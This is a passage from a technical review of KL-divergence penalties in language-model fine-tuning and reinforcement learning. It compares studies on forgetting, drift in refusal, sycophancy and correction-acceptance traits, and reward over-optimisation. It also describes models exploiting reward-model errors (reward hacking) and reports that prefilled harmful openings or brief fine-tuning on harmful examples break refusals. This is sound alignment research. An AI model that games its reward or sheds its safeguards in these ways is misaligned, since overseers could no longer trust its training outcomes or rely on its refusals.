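| With KL penalty, LoRA | 40.7 GB | 0.594 hours |

The extra time comes from the reference model's forward pass. The reference model needs no backward pass, so the penalty adds much less time than a second round of training would. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) estimate that the penalty adds 50% more computation, assuming a backward pass takes as much computation as a forward pass. The overhead falls to about 33% under the more usual assumption that a backward pass takes twice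 as much. Zhu and colleagues measured an overhead of 24%.

LoRA removes the need for a second copy of the model. The original weights never change, so switching off the adapter (the small added matrices) restores the reference model. The text still has to go through the model twice, once with the adapter on and once with it off, because the activations differ after the first adapted layer. In Zhu and colleagues' test, the LoRA version scored 39.5% on medical questions, compared with 42.0% for the version that trained all the weights.

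A developer could also run the reference model over the training set once and save its probabilities, since neither the model nor the text changes. Saving the full distribution for 10 million answer tokens would take about 2.6 terabytes, so this is practical mainly for the probabilities of the supplied token or the few most likely tokens. Either way, the method does not require the reference model after training, although Zhu and colleagues write that both models must also be loaded when the finished model is in use.

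### How much drift the penalty prevents

Elcock and colleagues ran the broadest test of whether the penalty protects behaviour. They trained all the weights of four instruction-tuned models (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B) on competition mathematics (the MATH dataset) and, separately, on programming problems (TACO). They measured 15 behaviours unrelated to either task: refusing harmful requests, resisting jailbreaks, truthfulness, hallucination, consistency of stated views, sycophancy, toxicity, bias, instruction-following, and six traits relevant to human control, such as power-seeking and willingness to accept correction.

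Without a penalty, SFT changed the measures by an average of 4.96 percentage points. Of 60 combinations of model and measure, 18 clearly shifted, 32 were equivalent to the original within the 5-point margin, and 10 were inconclusive. The largest changes were a fall of 26 points and a rise of 18. Changes were improvements about as often as deteriorations. RLVR on the same tasks changed the measures by an average of only 1.53 points and produced three clear shifts, all in Llama-3.1-8B. Two were improvements, in jailbreak resistance and stereotyping, and the third was a large rise in hallucination.

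The drift built up at different rates. Instruction-following in Qwen2.5-3B had fallen 7.4 points by the first mathematics checkpoint and 11.8 by the last, while sycophancy in one model worsened early and then partly recovered. Stopping early is an unreliable substitute for a constraint because much of the damage can occur by the time the model has learned the task.

Elcock and colleagues then added a reverse KL penalty, computed over the whole vocabulary, for Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They split the 15 aspects into finer measures, which gave 112 comparisons across the two models and two tasks:

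| β | Clearly shifted | Equivalent | Inconclusive | Mean absolute drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 33 | 47 | 4.68 points |
| 0.05 | 33 | 30 | 49 | 4.26 points |
| 0.1 | 27 | 35 | 50 | 3.80 points |
| 0.5 | 13 | 46 | 53 | 2.29 points |

A KL coefficient (β) of 0.05 made almost no difference to the counts, and 0.1 reduced the mean drift by about a fifth. Only 0.5 made a large difference, halving the drift. Even at 0.5, the researchers could show equivalence for only 46 of the 112 measures, and nearly half were inconclusive. Individual measures did not always improve as β rose. The researchers trained each configuration only once, so some of the smaller differences may come from the random seed.

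The penalty also undid beneficial changes, because it does not distinguish them from harmful ones. It pulls the refusal rate back towards the original whether fine-tuning has improved or damaged it. This may suit a developer who wants exactly the old behaviour, but if the original model had poor safeguards, a KL penalty is unlikely to preserve any accidental improvement.

Elcock and colleagues found a similar pattern when they measured the distance inside the model between examples with and without a trait. SFT shortened the distance for refusal and power-seeking but left it fairly stable for stereotyping and coordination with other AI systems. RLVR mostly preserved the distances. With the penalty, the refusal distance in Qwen2.5-3B after mathematics training was 87% of the original at β = 0.05 and 92% at higher coefficients. Internal differences from the original model kept growing during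 SFT even while some behaviour recovered, so a recovered score did not mean the model had returned to its earlier state.

Elcock and colleagues conclude that SFT with a KL penalty still preserves behaviour less well than RLVR. That is plausible, but the averages of 2.29 and 1.53 points come from different sets of models and measures. The RLVR runs also used a quarter to half the SFT learning rate and a small KL penalty (0.005), so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training on the model's own answers.

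### The price in learning

Elcock and colleagues' paper does not report task accuracy for the penalised models in either the main text or the appendix. This is a serious omission because the drift figures mean little without it. A penalised model may have drifted less only because it learned less of the task. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* reports that many stabilising methods mainly slow both task learning and general damage, rather than improving the trade-off between them.

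Other experiments give the price, and it varies a good deal. Riemer and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on five everyday writing tasks, such as simplifying text and composing headlines, with 1,000 examples each. They used four Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and seven random seeds. Forgetting is the fall in the average of six general tests, and learning is the rise in a score for similarity to the supplied answers:

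| β | Forgetting | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.4 points | 2.5 points |
| 0.001 | 8.4 points | 2.7 points |
| 0.01 | 1.2 points | 1.8 points |
| 0.1 | 0.0 points | 0.7 points |

At β = 0.001, the models learned as much as they did without a penalty and forgot about half as much, so the penalty improved the trade-off between learning and forgetting. At 0.01 they forgot very little but lost more than a quarter of the learning, and at 0.1 they lost most of it. Forgetting without a penalty grew with model size, from 9.3 points for the smallest model to 20.9 for the largest, so a developer can't assume that a larger model or a small adapter prevents forgetting. The learning in this study was modest, though. The models scored about 81 on similarity before training, and much of a 2.5-point rise could reflect style.

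*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) shows a steeper price at higher coefficients. Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from a teacher model to a student through training data that does not openly express it. The researchers trained a Qwen student with KL penalties of increasing strength and counted its misaligned replies:

| λ | Misaligned replies | Change in task accuracy, compared with SFT |
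|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26.3% | −0.7 points |
| 1 | 20.1% | −3.5 points |
| 1.5 | 13.6% | −6.5 points |
| 2 | 9.9% | −8.8 points |
| 5 | 3.6% | −12.3 points |

The KL penalty weights that barely reduced accuracy left a quarter of replies misaligned. Getting misalignment below 10% lowered accuracy by nearly nine points. In this case the model learns the unwanted trait from the same data as the task, which is harder to prevent than ordinary forgetting.

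The penalty's effect on task performance also seems to depend on how much of the task is new to the model. Zhu and colleagues tried SFT with and without a KL penalty on 10,000 examples. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 12.6% to 16.7% without the penalty and to 16.8% with it. On medicine, Llama-2-7B rose from 31.4% to 33.4% without it and fell to 31.0% with it. With 100,000 medical examples, plain SFT reached 35.7% and the penalised model 31.9%, so more data did not solve the problem. Zhu and colleagues suggest that mathematics training draws out ability the model already has, whereas learning new medical facts requires it to depart from the original model. They tested the two subjects on different models, so Llama-2 itself may be part of the explanation. A model can still learn facts with a penalty. When Zhu and colleagues combined forward KL with a task loss that weights tokens by probability,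 the medical score rose to 42.0%.

The penalty occasionally improves performance on the new task. In *Dataset Construction for Training LLM to Learn Analog Circuit Knowledge* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter model trained with a KL penalty scored 2.7 points higher on analog circuit questions than one trained with plain SFT, and smaller models gained more. This is probably because such questions also draw on general knowledge that plain SFT erodes.

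In *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that the KL penalty limits learning because its reference model is fixed. They say the penalty's gradient often conflicts with the task gradient, increasingly so as the model moves away from its starting point. Some conflict is inevitable because the two gradients must cancel at any solution, and the paper doesn't measure whether it makes training unstable.

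Their alternative first produces an ordinary fine-tuned model, then starts again from the original and trains it towards a blend of its own current probabilities and those of the fine-tuned model. On synthetic school mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B reached 93.6% this way, while its average on general tests fell from 57.1% to 53.3%. Plain SFT at a tenth of the usual learning rate reached 93.0%, with a general average of 49.6%. Their method needs 1.5 to 2 times as much computation as SFT. Yet according to their theory, the model should converge to the ordinary fine-tuned one, at least on the training prompts. If so, the benefit must come from incomplete convergence or from differences on other prompts, which the theory doesn't cover.

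### A negative result

Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Continual Learning*, report that a KL penalty does not prevent forgetting. Their paper proposes a different method, which restricts the directions in which the weights can change, and tests the penalty as the obvious alternative. They trained all the weights of Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons at length before answering, on worked solutions to questions about company accounts (FinQA) and, separately, to science questions. The penalty was reverse KL over the tokens of those solutions. Old skills are the average of five tests of science, general knowledge, arithmetic, coding and instruction-following, on which the original model scored 78.0%:

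| Training data | λ | New task | Old skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA | 0 | 73.4% | 23.6% |
| FinQA | 0.001 | 73.4% | 23.2% |
| FinQA | 0.01 | 71.3% | 21.3% |
| FinQA | 0.1 | 66.0% | 10.6% |
| Science | 0.001 | 81.7% | 62.5% |
| Science | 0.01 | 79.7% | 60.1% |
| Science | 0.1 | 75.9% | 64.3% |

On FinQA the weaker penalties changed little and the strongest made everything worse. With the strongest penalty, coding fell to zero and school arithmetic fell to 14%, from 94% in the original model. Even on FinQA, the model scored below the original, which gets 70.5% in the paper's main results. A penalty that pulls a model towards the reference should leave it between the reference and the unpenalised model, but this model scored below both of them, on the new task and on the old skills. That suggests a fault in the optimisation, or replies too malformed for the tests to score, more than a penalty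 that was too weak. Chavan and colleagues do not report the KL these runs reached, which would have shown whether the penalty kept the models close to the reference even on the training text.

The science results are harder to interpret because there was no run at λ = 0. In the paper's main results, plain SFT on science left old skills at 55.5%, below all three penalised runs. But the original model's score on one of the five tests differs by 13 points between the two sets of results, so something in the evaluation had changed. The run with λ = 0.001 is also 7 points above plain SFT, a bigger difference than such a small penalty is likely to make. Across the three science runs, the new-task score fell about 6 points as λ rose, and old skills showed no trend. The coding score went from 60% to 51% to 77%, which looks like noise.

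### Comparing the experiments

Chavan and colleagues' conclusion seems to contradict that of Elcock and colleagues, and Riemer and colleagues' results sharpen the puzzle, because they succeeded with the very coefficients that failed on FinQA:

| | Elcock and colleagues | Chavan and colleagues, FinQA | Riemer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights trained | All | All | LoRA |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 to 0.00002 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 |
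| Coefficients tried | 0.05 to 0.5 | 0.001 to 0.1 | 0.001 to 0.1 |
| What they measured | Alignment traits | Skills | Knowledge and skills |
| Change with no penalty | 4.68 points of drift | 54-point loss | 15.4-point loss |
| Change at the highest coefficient | 2.29 points of drift | 67-point loss | No loss |

The disagreement is partly due to penalty strength. Elcock and colleagues also saw little benefit at 0.05 and 0.1, and Chavan and colleagues never tried 0.5. The resting points calculated earlier suggest that a reverse KL penalty of 0.1 or less barely restrains a model that can memorise its training answers. Read this way, the two experiments agree where their coefficients overlap, except for the unexplained collapse on FinQA.

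Riemer and colleagues' success with a coefficient of 0.01 is harder to explain, but coefficients from different papers may not be on the same scale. If the software averages the task loss over tokens but sums the KL over the whole answer, a coefficient of 0.01 on a 200-token answer is equivalent to 2 with both terms averaged. The formulas in the three papers don't show whether this was done. LoRA and the small training sets may also have made drift easier to prevent.

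The choice of anchor prompts explains less, because all three groups applied the penalty to the fine-tuning data rather than to examples of the behaviour they wanted to keep. The fine-tuning data did differ between groups. Chavan and colleagues trained a reasoning model on long solutions written by other systems, and observed that SFT on such data often leaves the model unable to produce working code or follow a requested format. A penalty on the tokens of a financial calculation gives the model little guidance on how to lay out a program.

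The two studies differ most in their measurements, which could explain their different results even if both groups had trained identical models. Many of Elcock and colleagues' tests compare the probabilities a model assigns to fixed options, such as A and B. A model that could no longer sustain a long chain of reasoning might still pass these tests, but it would fail Chavan and colleagues' arithmetic and coding tests. Chavan and colleagues did not test refusals, truthfulness or sycophancy, so their result is not evidence that the penalty fails to protect those.

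The results are therefore compatible. A strong enough penalty reduced moderate drift in alignment traits, though how much it also reduced learning is unknown, and weak penalties did not prevent a severe loss of skills. Rerunning the FinQA experiment with λ between 0.5 and 5 and a lower learning rate, and recording the KL reached, would show whether the penalty was ineffective there or just too weak.

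## KL penalties in reinforcement learning and preference training

In reinforcement learning, a KL penalty applies to answers that the model writes itself, not to supplied ones. Training tries to maximise

expected reward − β × KL(fine-tuned model ‖ reference model).

The penalty uses reverse KL. The larger β is, the more reward an answer must earn to justify moving away from the reference model.

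### The model that maximises the objective

For a single prompt, let T(y) and R(y) be the probabilities that the fine-tuned and reference models give to a whole answer y. The objective is then

Σ T(y) × [reward(y) − β ln(T(y)/R(y))].

To find its maximum, define a new distribution that reweights the reference model's answers by their rewards:

T\*(y) = R(y) × exp(reward(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of R(y) × exp(reward(y)/β) over all answers and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives reward(y) = β ln(T\*(y)/R(y)) + β ln Z. Putting this into the objective turns it into

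β ln Z − β × KL(T ‖ T\*).

Z does not depend on the fine-tuned model, and KL is zero only when its two distributions match, so the best possible model is T\*.

Suppose the reference model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, and their rewards are 0 and 1. At β = 0.5, the second answer's weight is 0.1 × exp(2) = 0.74 and the first answer's is 0.9, so the second answer's probability rises to 0.74/1.64 = 0.45.

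| β | Probability of the rewarded answer | Reverse KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.07 nats |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.41 nats |
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 1.96 nats |
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 2.30 nats |

Answers with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference model, and an answer with zero probability under that model stays at zero. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling both leaves the optimum unchanged.

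### Origins, and the Bayesian reading

In *Sequence Tutor* (2016), Jaques and colleagues used this objective to train sequence models, with rewards that included rules of music theory. They started from a model already trained on data and maximised reward while staying close to it.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the KL penalty to GPT-2, using a reward learned from people's choices between texts. When the model was tuned with 5,000 of these comparisons, people preferred its continuations to the original model's 86% of the time. The penalty kept outputs varied and kept the model near the kind of text on which the learned reward was reliable. In the style tasks, it was also part of the task, because the judges rated only style and the researchers relied on the penalty for coherence. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) kept the penalty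 and, as Lambert notes in *Regularization*, added training on pretraining text to counter drops in scores on public tests.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains why the penalty works as it does. Without it, the best model gives the highest-scoring answer every time, even if a thousand others are nearly as good. With the penalty, the formula for T\* has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, exp(reward/β) as the evidence, and T\* as the posterior. In the example at β = 0.5, multiplying the second answer's prior odds of 1 to 9 by evidence of exp(2) = 7.4 gives posterior odds of 0.82 to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof of the same equivalence.

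On this reading, fine-tuning can fail either because the reward describes the wrong target or because training does not reach the target it describes. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account gives little help in choosing β. They also argue that the KL term explains the method's success more than reward maximisation does, since reward maximisation alone makes models degenerate. This argument is less convincing for rewards that only mark answers right or wrong, because many correct answers then tie for the top score and the objective does not force the model to settle on one.

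### Reward over-optimisation

The reward often comes from a neural network trained on human comparisons to predict which answer people would prefer. This reward model makes mistakes, and a language model trained against it learns to exploit them.

To measure this, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, so that they could check the true score at any time. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of them to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies. The gold score first rose and then fell, even as the proxy score went on rising. With d for the square root of the KL from the initial model, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

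d × (a − b ln d),

where a and b are constants fitted to each setup. This curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1).

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one and varied its strength, the gold score depended only on the KL the model had reached, so the penalty behaved like stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

They also found that KL is a poor way to compare methods. Sampling 1,000 answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score produces a KL of only 5.9 nats, while reinforcement learning used far more KL for a similar improvement. Some changes raise KL without affecting the reward, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour substantially.

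How much KL a developer can safely allow depends on how much preference data went into the reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, three smaller proxies and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the fit had an R² of 0.97 to 0.99.

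Because of the logarithm, extra data adds little to the possible gain. If every comparison were relevant to every prompt, the upper bound would stop rising at a KL of about 13.3 nats for 300,000 comparisons and 15.6 nats for 3 million. Ten times the data would raise the largest possible gain by only 8%. The theory assumes that rewards follow a bell curve, and the experiments selected or reweighted answers instead of training a model by reinforcement learning, so these figures don't show what KL budget to use in practice.

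### When a small KL gives no protection

The errors in a reward have heavy tails if extreme errors are more common than they would be under a bell curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when errors have heavy tails, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the original model, while being no more useful than the original.

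Imagine that a few bizarre answers receive a huge reward t by mistake. A model that gives them with probability 10/t raises its average reward by about 10. The cost in KL depends on how rarely the reference model gives such answers:

| Mistaken reward t | How often the tuned model gives these answers | KL if the reference probability is 1/t³ (heavy tail) | KL if the reference probability is exp(−t) (light tail) |
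|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10 nats |

If the reward errors are heavy-tailed, the model can make the KL arbitrarily small by exploiting larger and rarer errors. The rest of its answers need not change, so its usefulness need not change either. If the errors are light-tailed, exploiting them still requires a KL of about 10 nats, and genuine improvement may require less. Kwa and colleagues show that if light-tailed errors are also independent of true quality, a weak enough KL penalty leads to better answers.

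Tests for heavy tails in two open reward models used random text, ordinary model outputs and a search for high-scoring nonsense. Most results looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. Outputting the best nonsense from the search 1% of the time would have increased the KL divergence by 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. The danger is therefore theoretical for these models, and even with heavy tails, training might not find the harmful solution. A reward with a fixed maximum rules out this extreme case, though a model can still exploit errors within the reward's range.

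### DPO has no KL penalty in its loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, dispenses with the reward model. It starts from the equation above, reward(y) = β ln(T\*(y)/R(y)) + β ln Z. A standard model of human choice, the Bradley–Terry model, puts the probability that someone prefers answer w to answer l at σ(reward(w) − reward(l)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Both answers respond to the same prompt, so the ln Z terms cancel. Replacing T\* with the model in training gives the loss for each pair:

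−ln σ( β ln[T(w)/R(w)] − β ln[T(l)/R(l)] ).

The reference model appears in this formula, and people often conclude that DPO keeps the trained model close to it. But the loss depends only on how far the preferred answer has gained on the rejected one. Suppose the reference model gives each of the two answers probability 0.1, leaving 0.8 for all others:

| Tuned model | Preferred | Rejected | All other answers | Reverse KL |
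|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.495, in the original proportions | 0.55 nats |
| B | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9899, in the original proportions | 0.19 nats |
| C | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9899, all on one answer the reference gave once in a million | 13.6 nats |

In every row, the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's has grown by a factor of 100, so the DPO loss is the same. Models B and C have become less likely to give the preferred answer, and C almost always gives an answer that nobody rated.

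The loss also never reaches a minimum when each pair has a single, consistent label, because it keeps falling as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, for any positive β. The derivation would hold if the data covered all possible answers and recorded how often people preferred each one, but real datasets contain only a few pairs per prompt, usually with one label each.

Lambert describes one remedy, which adds an SFT term on the preferred answer. This would penalise models B and C, but it still sets no limit on KL. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO-type methods also over-optimise. The curve from Gao and colleagues fitted the results well, with GPT-4's preferences used in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem. A developer who uses DPO should therefore measure KL on fresh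 samples from the trained model.

### In the reward or in the loss

Reinforcement-learning software applies the penalty in one of two ways. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted it from the reward, so that each sampled answer earned

reward(y) − β ln(T(y)/R(y)).

The software treats this as a fixed number and makes high-scoring answers more likely. Averaged over many samples, the update follows the gradient of the objective at the start of this section.

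The other way is to estimate the KL from the sampled tokens, add β times the estimate to the loss, and differentiate it. The choice of estimator then changes what the penalty does. For Schulman's three estimators, on tokens sampled from the current model, calculus gives:

| Estimator in the loss | Effect of its average gradient |
|---|---|
| k1 | None |
| k2 | Reduces reverse KL |
| k3 | Reduces forward KL |

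k1 and k3 both estimate reverse KL, but neither has its gradient. The forward KL gradient that k3 produces pulls harder towards a behaviour the model has nearly lost, though here the pull arrives irregularly. If refusals have fallen from 90% to 1%, only about one sample in 100 contains a refusal, and that sample's gradient has a factor of about 90.

The two ways also differ in GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common algorithm for RLVR. GRPO samples several answers to each prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward and, in its usual form, divides by the standard deviation. If all the answers are correct and the KL penalty is part of the reward, the rewards differ only because of the penalty. Dividing by their standard deviation then almost cancels the penalty coefficient β, so a coefficient of 0.001 has about as strong an effect as 1.

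When the KL penalty is in the loss, dividing rewards by their standard deviation rescales them but not the penalty. If one answer in ten is correct, the standard deviation is 0.3, so the division makes the reward for a correct answer 3.3 times as large relative to the penalty. Two developers who both report β = 0.05 may therefore be constraining their models quite differently.

### Why many RLVR recipes drop the penalty

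A program that compares numbers is harder to fool than a learned reward model, so Ziegler and colleagues' main reason for the penalty is weaker in RLVR. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert reports that GLM-5's developers removed the penalty to speed up learning, and that the Kimi K3 recipe has neither a penalty nor a reference model. For TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and colleagues found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward. They set β to zero.

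Another cause of collapse in these long tasks is that the program generating answers and the program doing the training can assign different probabilities to the same tokens. The copy of the model that generates answers may also be several updates old. In TMax, instability increased when the agent took more than ten turns and was absent below five. Recent recipes therefore ignore tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the two copies. This makes each update safer but doesn't limit how far the model can move from the original over thousands of updates.

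An accurate answer checker also protects only the behavior it checks. A program that verifies arithmetic gives no reward for refusing harmful requests, so without the KL penalty, training could change whether the model refuses them, even if the checker is reliable.

### Training on the model's own answers

Even without a penalty, reinforcement learning tends to move a model less than SFT does. Suppose a model gives one correct answer with probability 0.3, another correct answer with probability 0.1, and wrong answers the rest of the time. Keeping only the correct answers and rescaling their probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25 gives a model that is always right, at a reverse KL of ln(1/0.4) = 0.92 nats from the original. SFT on a dataset that contains only the second answer leads to a model that always gives that answer, which is equally accurate but has a reverse KL of 2.30 nats.

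Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the first solution is the closest perfect one in reverse KL. T\* also approaches this solution as β goes to zero. They also prove that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the closest solution, but only under mathematical conditions that neural networks do not generally meet.

Their experiments used no KL penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with GRPO and with SFT, and tested it on six general benchmarks. GRPO left the general scores nearly unchanged. SFT lowered them, most sharply after training on mathematics, where the supplied solutions came from another model, DeepSeek R1. SFT also changed the model's internal features more. On random Wikipedia paragraphs, a measure of their similarity to the original model's features was 0.94 after GRPO and 0.56 after SFT, at similar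 accuracy on the new task.

To find out whether the advantage comes from using the model's own answers or from learning from wrong ones, Shenfeld and colleagues trained the model on the chemistry questions with four methods:

| | Learns from correct answers only | Learns from correct and incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own answers | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Answers from elsewhere | SFT | SimPO, a preference method |

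The two methods that used the model's own answers caused less forgetting and had a smaller KL divergence at the same accuracy. Learning from wrong answers made little difference.

A further test in a small image classifier shows that reinforcement learning isn't essential for limiting forgetting. The researchers calculated which correct labels would keep the classifier closest to its original predictions and used them for SFT. It forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. This suggests that forgetting depends on how far the training answers are from what the model would have given anyway. In the same classifier, reverse KL predicted forgetting almost as well as forward KL (R² of 0.93 and 0.96), so the choice of direction seems unimportant for predicting forgetting.

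### Does it protect refusals?

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested RLVR and SFT models on about 1,400 harmful prompts from five datasets, using an automatic judge to identify harmful answers. The share of harmful answers fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points across six models trained with RLVR on mathematics or code, but rose by 24.8 points across two models trained with SFT.

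These averages exaggerate the contrast. Two of the six RLVR models started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave harmful answers to 63% of the prompts from BeaverTails, the largest dataset. That share dropped to 53% and 38% after training, which pulls the average down but says little about whether RLVR preserves good safeguards. Models that started from the same well-behaved original make a fairer comparison:

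| Model | BeaverTails (1,000 prompts) | Physical safety (100 prompts) | Q-Harm (100 prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the original | 9.9% | 16% | 10% |
| After RLVR | 15.7% | 14% | 12% |
| OpenThinker-32B, after SFT | 27.5% | 35% | 33% |
| s1.1-32B, after SFT | 50.3% | 29% | 45% |

RLVR did some damage to safety, though much less than SFT. The 5.8-point rise on BeaverTails is about four times its standard error, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that RLVR leaves safety essentially unchanged. The comparison also does not isolate the training method, because other groups had produced the two SFT models with their own data and settings.

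Cho and colleagues also show theoretically that if an answer's safety is statistically independent of its correctness, the ideal RLVR model is exactly as safe as the reference model. Otherwise, the probability of a safe answer changes by at most the square root of the χ² divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions. This limit is weak at the KL coefficients they used, 0.0001 and 0.001, because the ideal model is then almost exactly the reference model restricted to correct answers. If the reference model is right half the time, the χ² divergence is 1, and the limit allows a change of 100 percentage points.

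The theory also treats each prompt separately. Responses to a harmful request earn no mathematics reward, so an ideal model would not change them. Real models use the same weights for both kinds of prompt, so training on mathematics can change how they respond to harmful requests. The better evidence for RLVR is empirical, including the small average drift that Elcock and colleagues measured.

### Penalising only changes among correct answers

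A KL penalty also holds the model to the reference model's mistakes. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates the cost. If the reference model answers correctly with probability q and a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the best model under a reverse KL penalty is correct with probability σ(ln[q/(1 − q)] + 1/β). The first example in this section is the case q = 0.1. The paper also gives a formula for forward KL, and the two behave very differently on hard problems:

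| Reference model is correct | Reverse KL, β = 0.5 | Reverse KL, β = 0.1 | Forward KL, β = 0.5 | Forward KL, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 45% | 99.96% | 59% | 91% |
| 0.1% of the time | 0.7% | 96% | 50% | 90% |
| 0.0001% of the time | 0.0007% | 2% | 50% | 90% |

A reverse KL penalty at β = 0.1 barely reduces accuracy on problems the reference model sometimes solves, but it keeps accuracy close to zero on problems the reference model almost never solves. Forward KL reduces accuracy by a similar amount at every level of difficulty, because it requires the model to keep giving some of the old wrong answers.

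The paper's alternative, correctness-conditioned KL (CoKL), splits the forward KL into three parts, which measure changes in how often the model is correct, in its mix of correct answers, and in its mix of incorrect answers. CoKL penalises only changes in the mix of correct answers. If the reference model solves a problem by one method 6% of the time and by another 2% of the time, the ideal CoKL model is always correct and uses the two methods in the same 3 to 1 ratio. This is the closest perfect solution that Shenfeld and colleagues describe, and CoKL can pull the model strongly towards it without lowering accuracy.

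To apply the penalty, the developer first has the reference model answer a set of anchor prompts and stores the answers that a checker accepts. During training, the penalty raises the probability of these stored answers. It also lowers the probability of the correct answers the current model gives, to cancel the effect on overall accuracy.

The researchers trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics and then on general chat, and measured how much mathematical ability the models kept. A mathematics score of 100 means no loss, and 0 means the loss from GRPO without a penalty. A chat score of 100 means the gain from GRPO without a penalty.

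| Penalty | 0.6B: maths / chat | 1.7B: maths / chat | 4B: maths / chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 68 / 85 | 26 / 102 | −340 / 78 |
| Forward KL | 71 / 93 | 73 / 98 | 45 / 102 |
| Forward KL towards correct answers only | 74 / 95 | 73 / 98 | 43 / 104 |
| CoKL | 72 / 101 | 75 / 101 | 46 / 104 |

CoKL had the best combined score at every size, but its lead over the next best method was only 1.4 to 2.4 points, which a different random seed might erase. The gap between forward and reverse KL is far larger. The 4-billion-parameter model scored much worse in mathematics with the reverse penalty than with no penalty, which suggests unstable training more than a flaw in reverse KL itself. Most of CoKL's benefit seems to come from storing correct answers from the reference model. Without that part of the method, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's mathematics score fell from 75 to 4.

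The experiments did not cover refusals, and CoKL looks poorly suited to them. If a developer counted a refusal as the correct answer to a harmful request, CoKL would preserve the mix of wordings among refusals but not how often the model refuses. In practice, it would push the refusal rate back up only when none of the model's sampled answers was a refusal. Forward KL towards correct answers only, the third method in the table, also penalises any fall in the total probability of a correct answer, so it is the more natural choice for a developer who wants the model to keep refusing.

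## Protecting selected tokens, internal features and weights

A KL penalty over the whole vocabulary restrains every change on the anchor prompts, including those the developer wants. If a behaviour such as refusal depends on only a small part of the model, a developer could constrain that part and train the rest freely. Researchers have tried this with output tokens, internal activations and weights. The evidence that refusal is localized is strongest for tokens and weakest for weights.

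### The opening tokens of an answer

Llama-2-7B-Chat begins 96% of its replies to a set of 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes these openings. They started the replies of the base Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training, with "I apologize, but I cannot", and the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. But when they started the chat model's replies with five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to produce harmful content 42% of the time.

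Fine-tuning changes the first few tokens of a response fastest. When Qi and colleagues trained the chat model on 100 harmful examples, attack success rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates. Training on harmless summaries of chat conversations also had most of its effect early, raising attack success to 22.1% after ten updates and only to 25.5% after more than 600. Qi and colleagues suggest that chat models assign very high probability to openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while answers in task datasets usually start with the content. This mismatch produces large gradients on the first few tokens, and the resulting updates may also disturb the openings of refusals.

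Their remedy is a loss that slows learning on a token as its probability moves away from the original. For the supplied token y at position t, the loss is

−(2/βₜ) ln σ(βₜ ln[T(y)/R(y)]),

where T and R are again the fine-tuned and reference models' probabilities. Its gradient is the ordinary SFT gradient multiplied by

2 / (1 + [T(y)/R(y)]^βₜ).

The multiplier is 1 at the start of training, when the two models agree, and shrinks as the supplied token becomes more likely:

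| Rise in the token's probability | Multiplier, β = 0.1 | Multiplier, β = 0.5 | Multiplier, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| 5 times | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
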